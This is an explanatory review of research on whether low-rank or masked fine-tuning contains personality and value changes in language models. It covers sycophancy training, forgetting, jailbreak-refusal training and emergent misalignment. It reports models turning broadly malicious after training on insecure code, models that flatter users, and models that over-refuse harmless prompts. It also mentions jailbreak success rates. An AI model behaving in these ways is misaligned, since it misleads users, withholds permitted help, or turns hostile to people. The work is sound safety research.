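# Does training fewer parameters confine a personality or value change in a language model?

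## What trait fine-tuning changes and how it can be restricted

A large language model is a neural network that uses a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one). Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a skill or change a trait, such as making it warmer or less inclined to flatter. The weights aren't divided up by trait, so training that changes one trait often changes others. An obvious remedy is to let fewer weights change, but researchers disagree about whether this works.

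Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights, from giving in to users, a habit known as sycophancy. They built 336 pairs of answers to teach the model to keep a correct answer when a user pushes back, and trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. They then ran two tests. In the first, the model's initial answer was right and the user objected without offering evidence. In the second, the initial answer was wrong and the model received a reference note supporting the right one.

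On EX-FEVER, a collection of true-or-false claims, the training reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure by 32.9 percentage points, as intended. A developer who measured only this would have considered the training a success and missed that the model had also become much harder to correct. The share of wrong answers that it corrected after seeing the note fell by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 when the note was presented as the user's own claim. Accuracy without a second turn fell by 7.1 points.

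This outcome is common but not inevitable. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and places, the same recipe cut yielding by 41.9 points and raised warranted correction by about ten. Ma and colleagues tried four models on four datasets. Training reduced yielding in twelve of the sixteen combinations, and in nine of those twelve, warranted correction got worse on at least one measure. In the other four combinations, all with Qwen3-8B, yielding went up. They trained the models with LoRA, a restricted method explained below, at rank 16. They didn't compare it with unrestricted training, so the results don't show whether the restriction helped or hurt, but they do show that a restriction of this kind is not enough by itself.

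### Target traits and spillover

The target trait is the disposition or value that fine-tuning is meant to change, which here is the tendency to give in to unsupported objections. Spillover is any accompanying change in other traits, values or abilities. It includes several different failures, and a method that prevents one may not prevent another.

The most obvious side effect is lost ability. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned every weight of Llama-2-13B to reduce sycophancy, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, fell from 33.89% to 25.32%. A drop in a benchmark score can overstate the loss of ability, however. Mistral-7B fell from 65.76% to 8.21% on StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning with yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in a form the scorer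 could read.

Changes in other traits are more surprising because they have no obvious link to the training examples. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. In the best-known case, discussed later in this section, training on flawed code produced hostility towards people.

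The target trait can also appear in situations where it is unwanted. For example, a model trained to doubt users could reject correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test for this. The experimenters took 1,000 questions that a model had got wrong, added a tentative suggestion of the correct answer from the user, and counted how often the model accepted it. Even with the best method for each of three models, the models did not accept between a fifth and just over a third of the correct suggestions.

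A model that stops correcting itself after anti-sycophancy training may have lost the ability to use new information, or it may still have that ability and revise its answers less. The most useful evidence comes from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). In each of two open models, the researchers found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models scored nearly the same as before on general benchmarks and could still work out the meaning of made-up labels from a few examples in the prompt, but they corrected fewer of their own mistakes when a reliable source pointed to the right answer. This shows that a model can become less likely to revise its answers while keeping its general ability to learn from a prompt. However, deleting weights is different from fine-tuning them, so the result doesn't show what happened inside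 Ma and colleagues' model.

It also shows why a sycophancy score is a poor guide on its own. Shapira and colleagues compared two frontier models from Anthropic and found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 was also much less likely to accept the same suggestion from a credible source, at 27% against 98%. The suggestion was correct in half of the questions in that comparison.

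### Full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. Each training step runs an example through the model, computes a loss (a number that is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability), and then computes the gradient, which states for each weight how the loss would respond to a small nudge. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

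The learning rate is a small constant that sets the size of the step. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the fine-tuned weights as the original weights plus a change, and note that the change contains as many numbers as the model. For OpenAI's GPT-3, their example, that meant 175 billion new numbers for every customised version.

A developer can choose which weights to train independently of the training data and the loss. For example, they can run Ma and colleagues' preference training, or ordinary training to imitate good answers, with all the weights trainable or with nearly all of them frozen.

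### Low-rank adaptation

Hu and colleagues designed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to save memory and storage. They were not trying to contain side effects. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves each original matrix frozen and adds a small trainable update to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the original matrix and W is the one the fine-tuned model uses. B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide matrix with r rows, and their product BA has the same shape as W₀. Training changes only A and B. At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the model starts out identical to the original.

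The number r is the rank. At rank one, B is a single column and A is a single row. A reduces any input to one number, and B adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. So the update can only move the output forwards or backwards along a single line. At rank 32, it can move the output along 32 independent directions.

The constant α scales the update. Hu and colleagues divide it by the rank r to reduce retuning when they change r, and they note that, with the Adam optimiser, adjusting α has roughly the same effect as adjusting the learning rate. An experimenter who raises r without changing α also shrinks the multiplier α/r, so a comparison between ranks may reflect both changes.

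LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count for one matrix as r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the rank, compared with inputs × outputs for the full matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, which has 25 million weights, LoRA trains 10,000 parameters at rank 1 (0.04%) and 320,000 at rank 32 (1.28%). It would match the full matrix's parameter count at rank 2,500.

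A rank-one LoRA update to a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix trains only 0.04% as many numbers as the matrix contains, but it changes practically every weight in it. The update is the product of a column of 5,000 numbers and a row of 5,000, which has 25 million entries, in general none of them zero. LoRA therefore limits the rank of the change but not which weights in the matrix can change. Hu and colleagues expected LoRA to get gradually closer to full fine-tuning as the rank increased, but later work on personality changes has put that in doubt.

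### Single-layer adapters and parameter masks

The other two restrictions control where in the model the update is applied. A language model passes text through a sequence of layers, and developers commonly attach LoRA updates to all of them. A single-layer adapter is a LoRA update attached to just one layer, with every other layer frozen. *Emergent misalignment on a budget*, an online write-up, used single-layer adapters of rank 4 or 32 at layer 20, 30, 40 or 50 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised for code.

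Freezing the other layers fixes their weights, but every layer after the adapter still receives an altered input and passes the alteration on. A change confined to one place in the weights can therefore affect every answer the model gives.

A parameter mask is a rule that lets only selected weights change. The selection can be very fine, down to individual weights, or it can go by component: attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, or neurons, the single units of the feed-forward part of a layer. In the usual implementation, which Ansell, Vulić and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models*, describe, the software keeps a list with one entry per weight, 1 for trainable and 0 for frozen, and multiplies each gradient by its entry:

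new weight = old weight − (learning rate × mask × gradient)

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.3, a trainable weight moves by 0.003. For a frozen weight, the mask multiplies this update by zero, so the weight doesn't change even if moving it would greatly reduce the loss. Some optimisers also shrink every weight slightly at each step (weight decay), and the developer has to switch that off for the frozen weights too. Masking in this way needs a lot of memory, since the mask and the gradient are each as large as the model. Chen and colleagues instead tell the software not to compute gradients for frozen components.

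Someone still has to decide which weights get a 1. Ansell and colleagues list several methods from earlier work. One keeps the weights with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. Another runs full fine-tuning first and keeps the weights that changed most. Chen and colleagues pick attention heads by their measured effect on sycophantic answers, a method they call pinpoint tuning. All of these methods aim to select weights that matter for the target, but none, as described, includes a check for whether the same weights also matter for something else.

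### Emergent misalignment and how researchers measure it

Most of the evidence on whether restricting training confines a change of character comes from variations on one experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) describes the training set as 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, such as one that allowed a database attack. The answers did not mention the flaw or state any bad intent.

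Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. According to the paraphrase in *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a personal blog, two of the questions were what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it thought of humans and AIs. Some of the answers were malicious, ranging from misogyny to a wish to destroy humanity. They are examples of emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Drake and Eberstadt give the original rates as roughly 20% of responses for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. The rate was 4.7% for the open Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Betley and colleagues trained with LoRA at rank 32.

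*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control experiments in which the effect did not arise. The training code was secure in one, and in the other it was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. So neither training on code nor exposure to vulnerable code is enough on its own to cause the effect.

A second language model scores each answer separately for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. The coherence threshold keeps nonsensical answers from being counted as misaligned. The broad misalignment rate, which later results depend on, is the share of answers to the unrelated questions that count as misaligned.

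Betley and colleagues report misaligned answers as a share of coherent answers only, whereas Drake and Eberstadt divide by all answers, which gives a lower figure whenever a model produces some incoherent ones. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen2.5-Coder recipe, the same 400 answers gave 6.6% by the first method and 4.8% by the second. The 95% confidence interval on the first figure is 4.3% to 10.1%, so differences of a point or two between experiments mean very little. The choice of judge seems a smaller concern, because Drake and Eberstadt's judge and the original, GPT-4o, agreed on whether an answer was misaligned in 97.8% of 678 cases.

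### KL divergence

A misalignment rate covers eight questions. For a general measure of how far fine-tuning has moved a model, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the next token. If P is the fine-tuned model's distribution and Q the original's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token x. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they part. Swapping P and Q gives a different number, so the order matters. Say the original model gives two tokens a probability of one half each. If fine-tuning moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.02 with natural logarithms; if it moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.37.

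Chen and colleagues computed KL divergence on 1,000 passages of web text, each cut to at most 128 tokens. Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-13B against sycophancy gave a KL divergence of 0.0476, which is small compared with the example above, but it raised the rate at which the model kept its answer when challenged from 0.08% to 61.55%. An average over web text can stay low even when behaviour in one kind of conversation changes greatly, so a low KL divergence is decent evidence that a model's general use of language has survived, but much weaker evidence about its character.

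### Three views of restriction

Chen and colleagues take the view that training only the components behind the target trait protects the model's other abilities, because the rest of the model stays frozen. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), from FAR.AI, presents the hypothesis that tight restriction makes broad change more likely, because a small update has too little room to build a narrow new skill and instead amplifies an existing general persona. A third view is that the training data matters more than either of these effects. Drake and Eberstadt's results support it. When they trained every weight in their Qwen2.5-32B models, insecure code led to about 0% broad misalignment and bad medical advice led to about 22%.

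## The case that training fewer parameters protects the rest of the model

The basic argument for training fewer parameters is that a model's knowledge and habits are all stored in its weights, and training can't overwrite weights that the developer has frozen. This applies almost literally to a parameter mask, because a developer who knows which weights a trait depends on can train those and freeze the rest. Pinpoint tuning of sycophancy-related heads follows this reasoning. For LoRA, the argument is that a small update can change the weights in only a few directions, so it should overwrite less.

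A rank-16 update to a layer with 5,000 inputs leaves the layer's response to 4,984 independent input directions unchanged. But nearly all real inputs are mixtures that include at least a little of the other 16 directions, which the update does respond to.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, worked out when this should protect an existing ability. They analysed a model much simpler than a language model, a single matrix that has already learned a base task and then trains on a new one. The two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions. In the new data, the directions that matter for the base task carry only faint noise, which has no bearing on the right answer. Full fine-tuning lowers the loss as far as it will go, so it removes the model's response to that noise and wipes out the base task in the process. A low-rank update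 can't do both jobs at once. It uses its rank on the new task first, where the loss falls most, and only the spare rank goes into erasing the old one. Apart from a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks, the damage has a limit:

loss on the base task ≤ C × (spare rank / intrinsic dimension of the base task)

Here C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the base task and always outputs zero. The intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the base task is spread across. If the developer allows three more ranks than the new task needs, the loss on a base task of dimension 118.5 rises by at most 2.5% of C, while the loss on one of dimension 15.5 can rise by 19%. In a simulation with a base task of dimension 1.2, no rank worked well for both the base task and the new one.

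So the theorem favours low-rank training when the new behaviour is simple and the ability worth keeping is complex. The case is weaker for character traits. The theorem assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, which may be roughly true of refusing harmful requests and doing algebra, but it is disputed whether two traits, such as sycophancy and openness to correction, share directions. Even without any overlap, a single spare rank could erase most of a trait that depends on only one or two directions.

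### Learning less and forgetting less

The best-known measurements are in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, now an old model, on code or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or a much smaller set of questions with answers. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and searched for a good learning rate for each method. They measured learning with GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science.

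After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of the programming problems and scored 54.5% on tests of its older abilities. The model trained with LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%. LoRA models with higher ranks generally learned more and forgot more.

The LoRA models may have forgotten less only because they learned less, an objection that applies to nearly all the evidence for restriction. Biderman and colleagues raise it too, and compare the methods at equal levels of learning. On the code questions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, at 49.8% against 49.7%, and still forgot less. But rank 16 reached only 35.8% at the same stage of training, so the favorable result came from a fairly high-rank update. In mathematics, the restriction reduced learning and protected almost nothing. After training on mathematical web pages, LoRA at rank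 256 reached 20.3% on GSM8K, against 29.3% for full fine-tuning, yet their scores on the older abilities were almost the same (61.6% and 61.3%).

LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting, either. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained with ordinary LoRA lost substantial accuracy on earlier material. Penalizing changes that would disturb that material preserved about four percentage points of accuracy. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting but also reduced or slowed learning.

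### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that restriction itself can help in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six text-classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy. They then measured how well each model still predicted text like its original training data. The LoRA models forgot less on all six tasks, and this can't be because they learned less, since they had learned the new tasks equally well.

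The same researchers also found a way in which LoRA does damage. Singular value decomposition is a standard method for breaking a matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions in each fine-tuned matrix with all the directions in the original. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions nearly always had close matches in the original, but after LoRA some had none. These unmatched directions are called intruder dimensions, defined as directions whose cosine similarity with every original direction is below a chosen threshold. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

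Whether intruders appear depends on the rank and on α, the constant that scales the LoRA update. In Llama-2-7B, they appeared at ranks up to at least 256, became less common beyond a certain rank, and were absent at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics. When α stayed at 8, models of every rank had intruders. These models also forgot more than models in which α was twice the rank, despite equivalent scores on the new task.

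To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened them after training. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, they cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Forgetting fell by a third and test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that the intruders caused the forgetting, and it suggests that much of the damage from LoRA is unnecessary for learning the task.

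A low rank therefore doesn't guarantee a small disturbance. With a high enough learning rate, rank-8 LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning. The researchers also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. The model forgot earlier tasks faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. A developer who applies a series of small personality updates to one model might see similar forgetting, although the researchers didn't train any personality traits in this experiment.

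### Low-rank safety training

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is closer to trait editing than training it to write code is. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 4,000 jailbreaks, each paired with a safe reply. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to trick a model into answering a harmful request. The researchers then measured how often new jailbreaks succeeded, and tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and mathematics with MATH-500.

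| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 70.43% | 71.2% |
| | Full | 0.05% | 67.22% | 60.4% |
| | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.47% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30% | 54.48% | 45.8% |
| | Full | 0.05% | 9.34% | 32.6% |
| | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.49% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70% | 56.81% | 10.0% |
| | Full | 0.00% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
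| | LoRA | 7.15% | 53.36% | 12.6% |

The Llama result is the most striking because LoRA stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as full fine-tuning and kept almost all of the model's other scores. The fully fine-tuned model scored 9.34% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions, so it probably hadn't lost its knowledge. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. If those refusals explain most of the drop, LoRA prevented an unwanted change of character that looked like a loss of ability on the benchmark.

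With imitation training, LoRA's advantage doesn't seem to come only from teaching less. LoRA did leave more jailbreaks working on Qwen and Mistral than full fine-tuning did. But when the researchers mixed 12,000 ordinary examples into full fine-tuning to preserve general skills, 16.25% of the jailbreaks worked on Qwen and it scored 61.4% on MATH-500, both worse than with LoRA trained on safety data alone. With preference training, 29.4% of the jailbreaks worked on Qwen after LoRA, against 15.95% after full fine-tuning, so LoRA's better mathematics score there (71.6% against 66.4%) may partly reflect weaker safety training.

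Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three open reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA with ranks as low as one. They saved a copy after every pass through the data, which makes it possible to check whether full fine-tuning would have done better had it stopped sooner. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning scores close to the originals, with slight drops in a few cases. In the 14-billion-weight model, rank one gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on a mathematics competition and close to the best on a set of science questions. The full fine-tuning updates had stable ranks of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers, which suggests that much of the change wasn't needed for refusal.

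The advantage disappeared when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and tested whether it could still follow instructions. Their theorem could explain this if following instructions involves fewer dimensions than mathematical reasoning. But the model's size seems at least as likely a reason. It was much smaller than the others, and in Mou and colleagues' experiments LoRA worked well on ordinary chat models with seven and eight billion weights.

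Researchers also disagree about why LoRA protects anything. Mou and colleagues report that the safety update was largely perpendicular to the original matrix's directions, and they conclude that the two don't interfere. But intruder dimensions are also nearly perpendicular to the original directions, and Shuttleworth and colleagues showed that they cause forgetting. Perhaps the strength of the new directions matters. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies a simplified attention model in which forgetting seems to begin abruptly once the low-rank update passes a certain size. That would explain how a perpendicular update could be harmless when weak and destructive when strong, though there is still little evidence from real models.

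### Over-refusal at rank 128

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, directly measured an unwanted trait, excessive refusal. Their method trains a model to refuse harmful requests through several independent internal directions, so that a jailbreak can't disable refusal by suppressing just one. This kind of training can make a model refuse too much, so they recorded its compliance rate, the share of harmless prompts it doesn't refuse. They tested it on 1,000 everyday instructions and 50 prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, and identified refusals by searching for keywords.

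With full fine-tuning, Llama3-8B complied with 95.2% of the harmless prompts. With LoRA at rank 128, which trained about 5% as many parameters as the model has, it complied with 97.2%. Gemma2-9B complied with 86.1% after full fine-tuning and 94.4% after LoRA. Resistance to jailbreaks and general accuracy stayed within about 0.6 points of the full fine-tuning results, so the LoRA models' higher compliance with harmless prompts did not come from learning less about refusal.

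The Llama difference is small, however. The full fine-tuning figures match a plain average of the scores on the two sets of prompts, which gives the 50 dangerous-sounding prompts as much weight as the 1,000 ordinary ones. One answer among the 50 therefore moves the rate by one point, and the Llama gain amounts to two answers. The Gemma gain is more convincing, because even a perfect score on the ordinary prompts would account for less than two of its 8.3 points. Averaged the same way, the original models' compliance rates were about 98.5% and 98.7%, so LoRA reduced the side effect without removing it. Coalson and Hong suggest only that training fewer parameters may be the reason.

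A compliance rate measures only one kind of spillover. A model could become more flattering or more hostile and still answer every harmless prompt, and a keyword search wouldn't detect either change.

### Sparse updates

LoRA changes how a layer treats almost every input. A sparse update trains only a small selection of the model's parameters. Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly in continual learning, where a model has to learn new information without losing the old. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model of 1.3 billion weights in which they had replaced one feed-forward layer with a table of a million memory slots. Each token reads only a few of the slots. Training changes only the 500 slots that the current examples use most often relative to ordinary text, and the rest of the model stays frozen.

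The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts in sequence and then tested it on questions about other facts. Its score on those questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method. The sparse method also learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. It used a different optimiser in the main results, so the comparison isn't exact, but it also forgot less when all three methods used the same one.

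How much the model forgot depended on which slots the software trained. When it picked the same number of slots by raw frequency of use, the model learned about as much but forgot more, presumably because the most frequently used slots also have many other uses. This supports masking, as long as the selection also accounts for what else each parameter does.

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, tried the same idea on an existing model by adding memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and their results are much less favourable. The model's score on medical exam questions rose from 34.4% to 36.9% with the sparse method, 39.0% with LoRA and 39.8% with full fine-tuning. Its score on general trivia fell from 25.6% to 25.2%, 19.3% and 16.3% respectively. The more a method raised the medical score, the more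 it lowered the trivia score. A variant of the sparse method that could also adjust how strongly each memory layer contributed scored higher on the medical questions (37.8%) but lower on trivia (22.3%), which again looks like a trade-off between learning and retention.

The trade-off between learning and forgetting isn't universal. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes tests in which fully fine-tuned models learned little and still lost much of their ability to reason. But the number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to forgetting. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, LoRA trained about nine million parameters. The sparse method caused far less forgetting, even though it could update 44 million over the whole run, with at most 1.4 million in any one step. The amount a model's answers change may predict forgetting better than the number of trainable parameters does.

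### Retained ability and changed character

Almost all of these experiments measure forgetting with tests of knowledge, language or reasoning. They give developers some reason to expect a restricted update to preserve a model's mathematical ability, but much less reason to expect it to preserve the model's honesty or attitude to users. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which LoRA fine-tuning unintentionally weakened a model's safety behaviour. On true-or-false claims, Ma and colleagues' anti-sycophancy training, which also used LoRA, reduced a model's willingness to correct itself far more than its accuracy.

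Mathematical ability probably depends on a great many directions, so a small update can damage only a little of it, whereas some traits seem to depend on very few. This could explain the difference. When Coalson and Hong removed a single direction from the activations of four models, the models' refusal of harmful requests largely collapsed. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-one experiment, an update with one direction per matrix hardly affected the models' reasoning but changed how they responded to many different kinds of harmful requests.

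## The case that low rank pushes a model towards a broad change of character

In June 2025, Chris Cundy of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, proposed that restricting training to a LoRA update could make a change spread instead of containing it. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* describes two ways a model could get better at producing insecure code. It could learn which flaws fit which programs, which takes many adjustments that respond to the details of a request. Or it could act more like a character who would hand over insecure code without comment. If the model already picked up such a character from its original training text, amplifying it should take much less adjustment. A LoRA update has little room for new task-specific features, so Cundy expects it to amplify the existing character, which he calls "method-acting".

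He predicts that misalignment will peak at an intermediate rank, because a very low-rank update can't learn anything new and a very high-rank one can learn the task directly, as full fine-tuning would. His own tests gave an average peak near rank 50, though the data were noisy. But the hypothesis doesn't obviously imply an intermediate peak. If amplifying an existing character needs little capacity, rank one should be enough, and in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments rank one did produce the most misalignment. A hypothesis that fits a peak at either rank is hard to refute by varying the rank alone, so evidence about the mechanism matters a lot.

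The hypothesis also depends on the character existing before fine-tuning, and there is fairly good evidence that it does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4o's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler features, on text from GPT-4o's original training, not on the fine-tuning examples. One of its 2.1 million features corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in misaligned versions suppressed them.

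### How a rank-one update affects unrelated prompts

An update with very few parameters might seem able to affect only a few kinds of prompt. The algebra of a rank-one update shows why this need not be so. Let x be the input to a layer, a the update's row, b its column and s the scaling factor α/r. The layer's output is then

W₀x + s·b(a·x)

The number a·x sets how far the update moves the output along b, so the output stays the same only if a·x is zero. Suppose a·x is 2 for a training prompt about code and 1.6 for an unrelated question about history. The update moves the output by 2s·b for the code prompt and by 1.6s·b for the history question. The output for the history question therefore moves 80% as far, in the same direction, even though the training data contained no history.

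*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly describes LoRA as conditional steering. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and here it is conditional because its strength depends on the input.

A rank-one update can spill over to unrelated prompts, but it doesn't have to. A different row might give 2 for the code prompt and 0 for the history question, and an update with that row would leave the history answer unchanged. But if the training set contains only coding requests, nothing in training favours that row, because a push on history questions doesn't raise the loss. The same is true of full fine-tuning, which can also push every input in one direction. Cundy's hypothesis therefore also requires that training at higher rank leads to a more specific solution that relies less on the general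 push.

Something close to the general push occurs in real models. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on several tasks, including choosing consistently between risky and safe options. They attached a rank-64 LoRA update to one layer and recorded the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the update moved the model's activations along nearly the same line in both texts. In a model trained to choose safe options, that line was associated with words such as "cautious".

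On most of the tasks, a single steering vector trained without LoRA generalised at least as well as the LoRA update. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) also reports that one vector could reproduce behaviour learned through a LoRA update. These results support the idea that fine-tuning often produces a general push. They give less support to the idea that limited rank causes this, because the Gemma update had 64 directions available and used essentially one.

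### Drake and Eberstadt's comparison

A direct test has to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data. Cundy couldn't do this because full fine-tuning needed too much memory, but Drake and Eberstadt could. They fine-tuned two versions of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples. The base model had only its original training, while the instruct model had also been trained by its developers to follow instructions. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on the same 6,000 requests answered with secure code.

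The standard LoRA update had rank 32 and covered every linear layer. LoRA and full fine-tuning started from identical weights, used the same prompt format and made one pass through the data. The learning rate was 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. In the instruct model, training on insecure code led to a broad misalignment rate of 3.41% with LoRA and 0.34% with full fine-tuning. In the base model, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%.

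The secure-code control isolates the effect of the flaws in the code. Relative to that control, insecure code raised the instruct model's rate of misaligned answers by 3.31 percentage points with LoRA (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 6.28) and by 0.16 points with full fine-tuning (−0.06 to 0.47). The difference between the methods held across four random seeds. It also held when the learning rate and number of training passes changed, and at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning with any of those settings.

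The difference between the methods seems real for this model family and dataset, rather than a result of the format of the answers. Fully fine-tuned models often replied in code even to ordinary questions, and code is unlikely to express hatred of humanity, which could have explained their low rate of misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by fully fine-tuning the code-specialised version of the model and prompting it to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose answers from 26% to 88%. Only two of the 114 coherent prose answers were misaligned.

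### The training loss along the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference much as Cundy does. Their account relies on a persona direction, which is the model's average activations on misaligned answers minus its average activations on aligned ones. When they added this direction to the activations of another model that shared only the original pretraining, that model's broad misalignment rate averaged 2.83% over three seeds, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but it shows that the direction can cause misaligned answers.

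They then tested whether moving along this direction would help a model fit the training examples. They shifted the activations slightly towards the persona while the model processed the training answers, and measured the slope of the loss, which is negative if the shift lowers the loss. In the instruct model before fine-tuning, the slope was −0.52 on insecure code, −0.37 on secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope on that data was about −0.004, and shifting the activations in either direction changed the loss by at most 0.01.

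On their reading, the persona is at first an easy way to reduce the loss, and a low-rank update produces it. Full fine-tuning teaches the model to write insecure code directly, after which the persona can't reduce the loss any further. This reading fits results from a smaller model, the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, where the slope on insecure code was close to that of a random direction and LoRA caused little misalignment.

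The slopes are weaker evidence than they first appear. The slope on secure code was 71% as steep as on insecure code, yet LoRA training on secure code produced almost no misalignment. So a downward slope is not enough to make a model adopt the persona. Much of the slope may come from something the two datasets share, such as the switch from conversation to code.

The near-zero slope after full fine-tuning is also ambiguous. It might only mean that training had nearly finished, since training tends to use up the changes that would lower the loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because models fully fine-tuned on harmful advice kept slopes of 0.106 to 0.150 in size. But Drake and Eberstadt measured slopes only before training and after full fine-tuning. Measuring them during LoRA training would show more directly whether the loss fell because the model moved towards the persona.

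### Where the weight updates point

If LoRA amplifies the persona, its weight update should lie unusually close to the persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much of each update lay along that direction, as a multiple of the amount expected from a random baseline of the same size, and pooled the results over four seeds.

| Model and method | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
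| Instruct, LoRA | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| Instruct, full | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Base, LoRA | 3.15 | 1.37 |
| Base, full | 1.32 | 1.28 |

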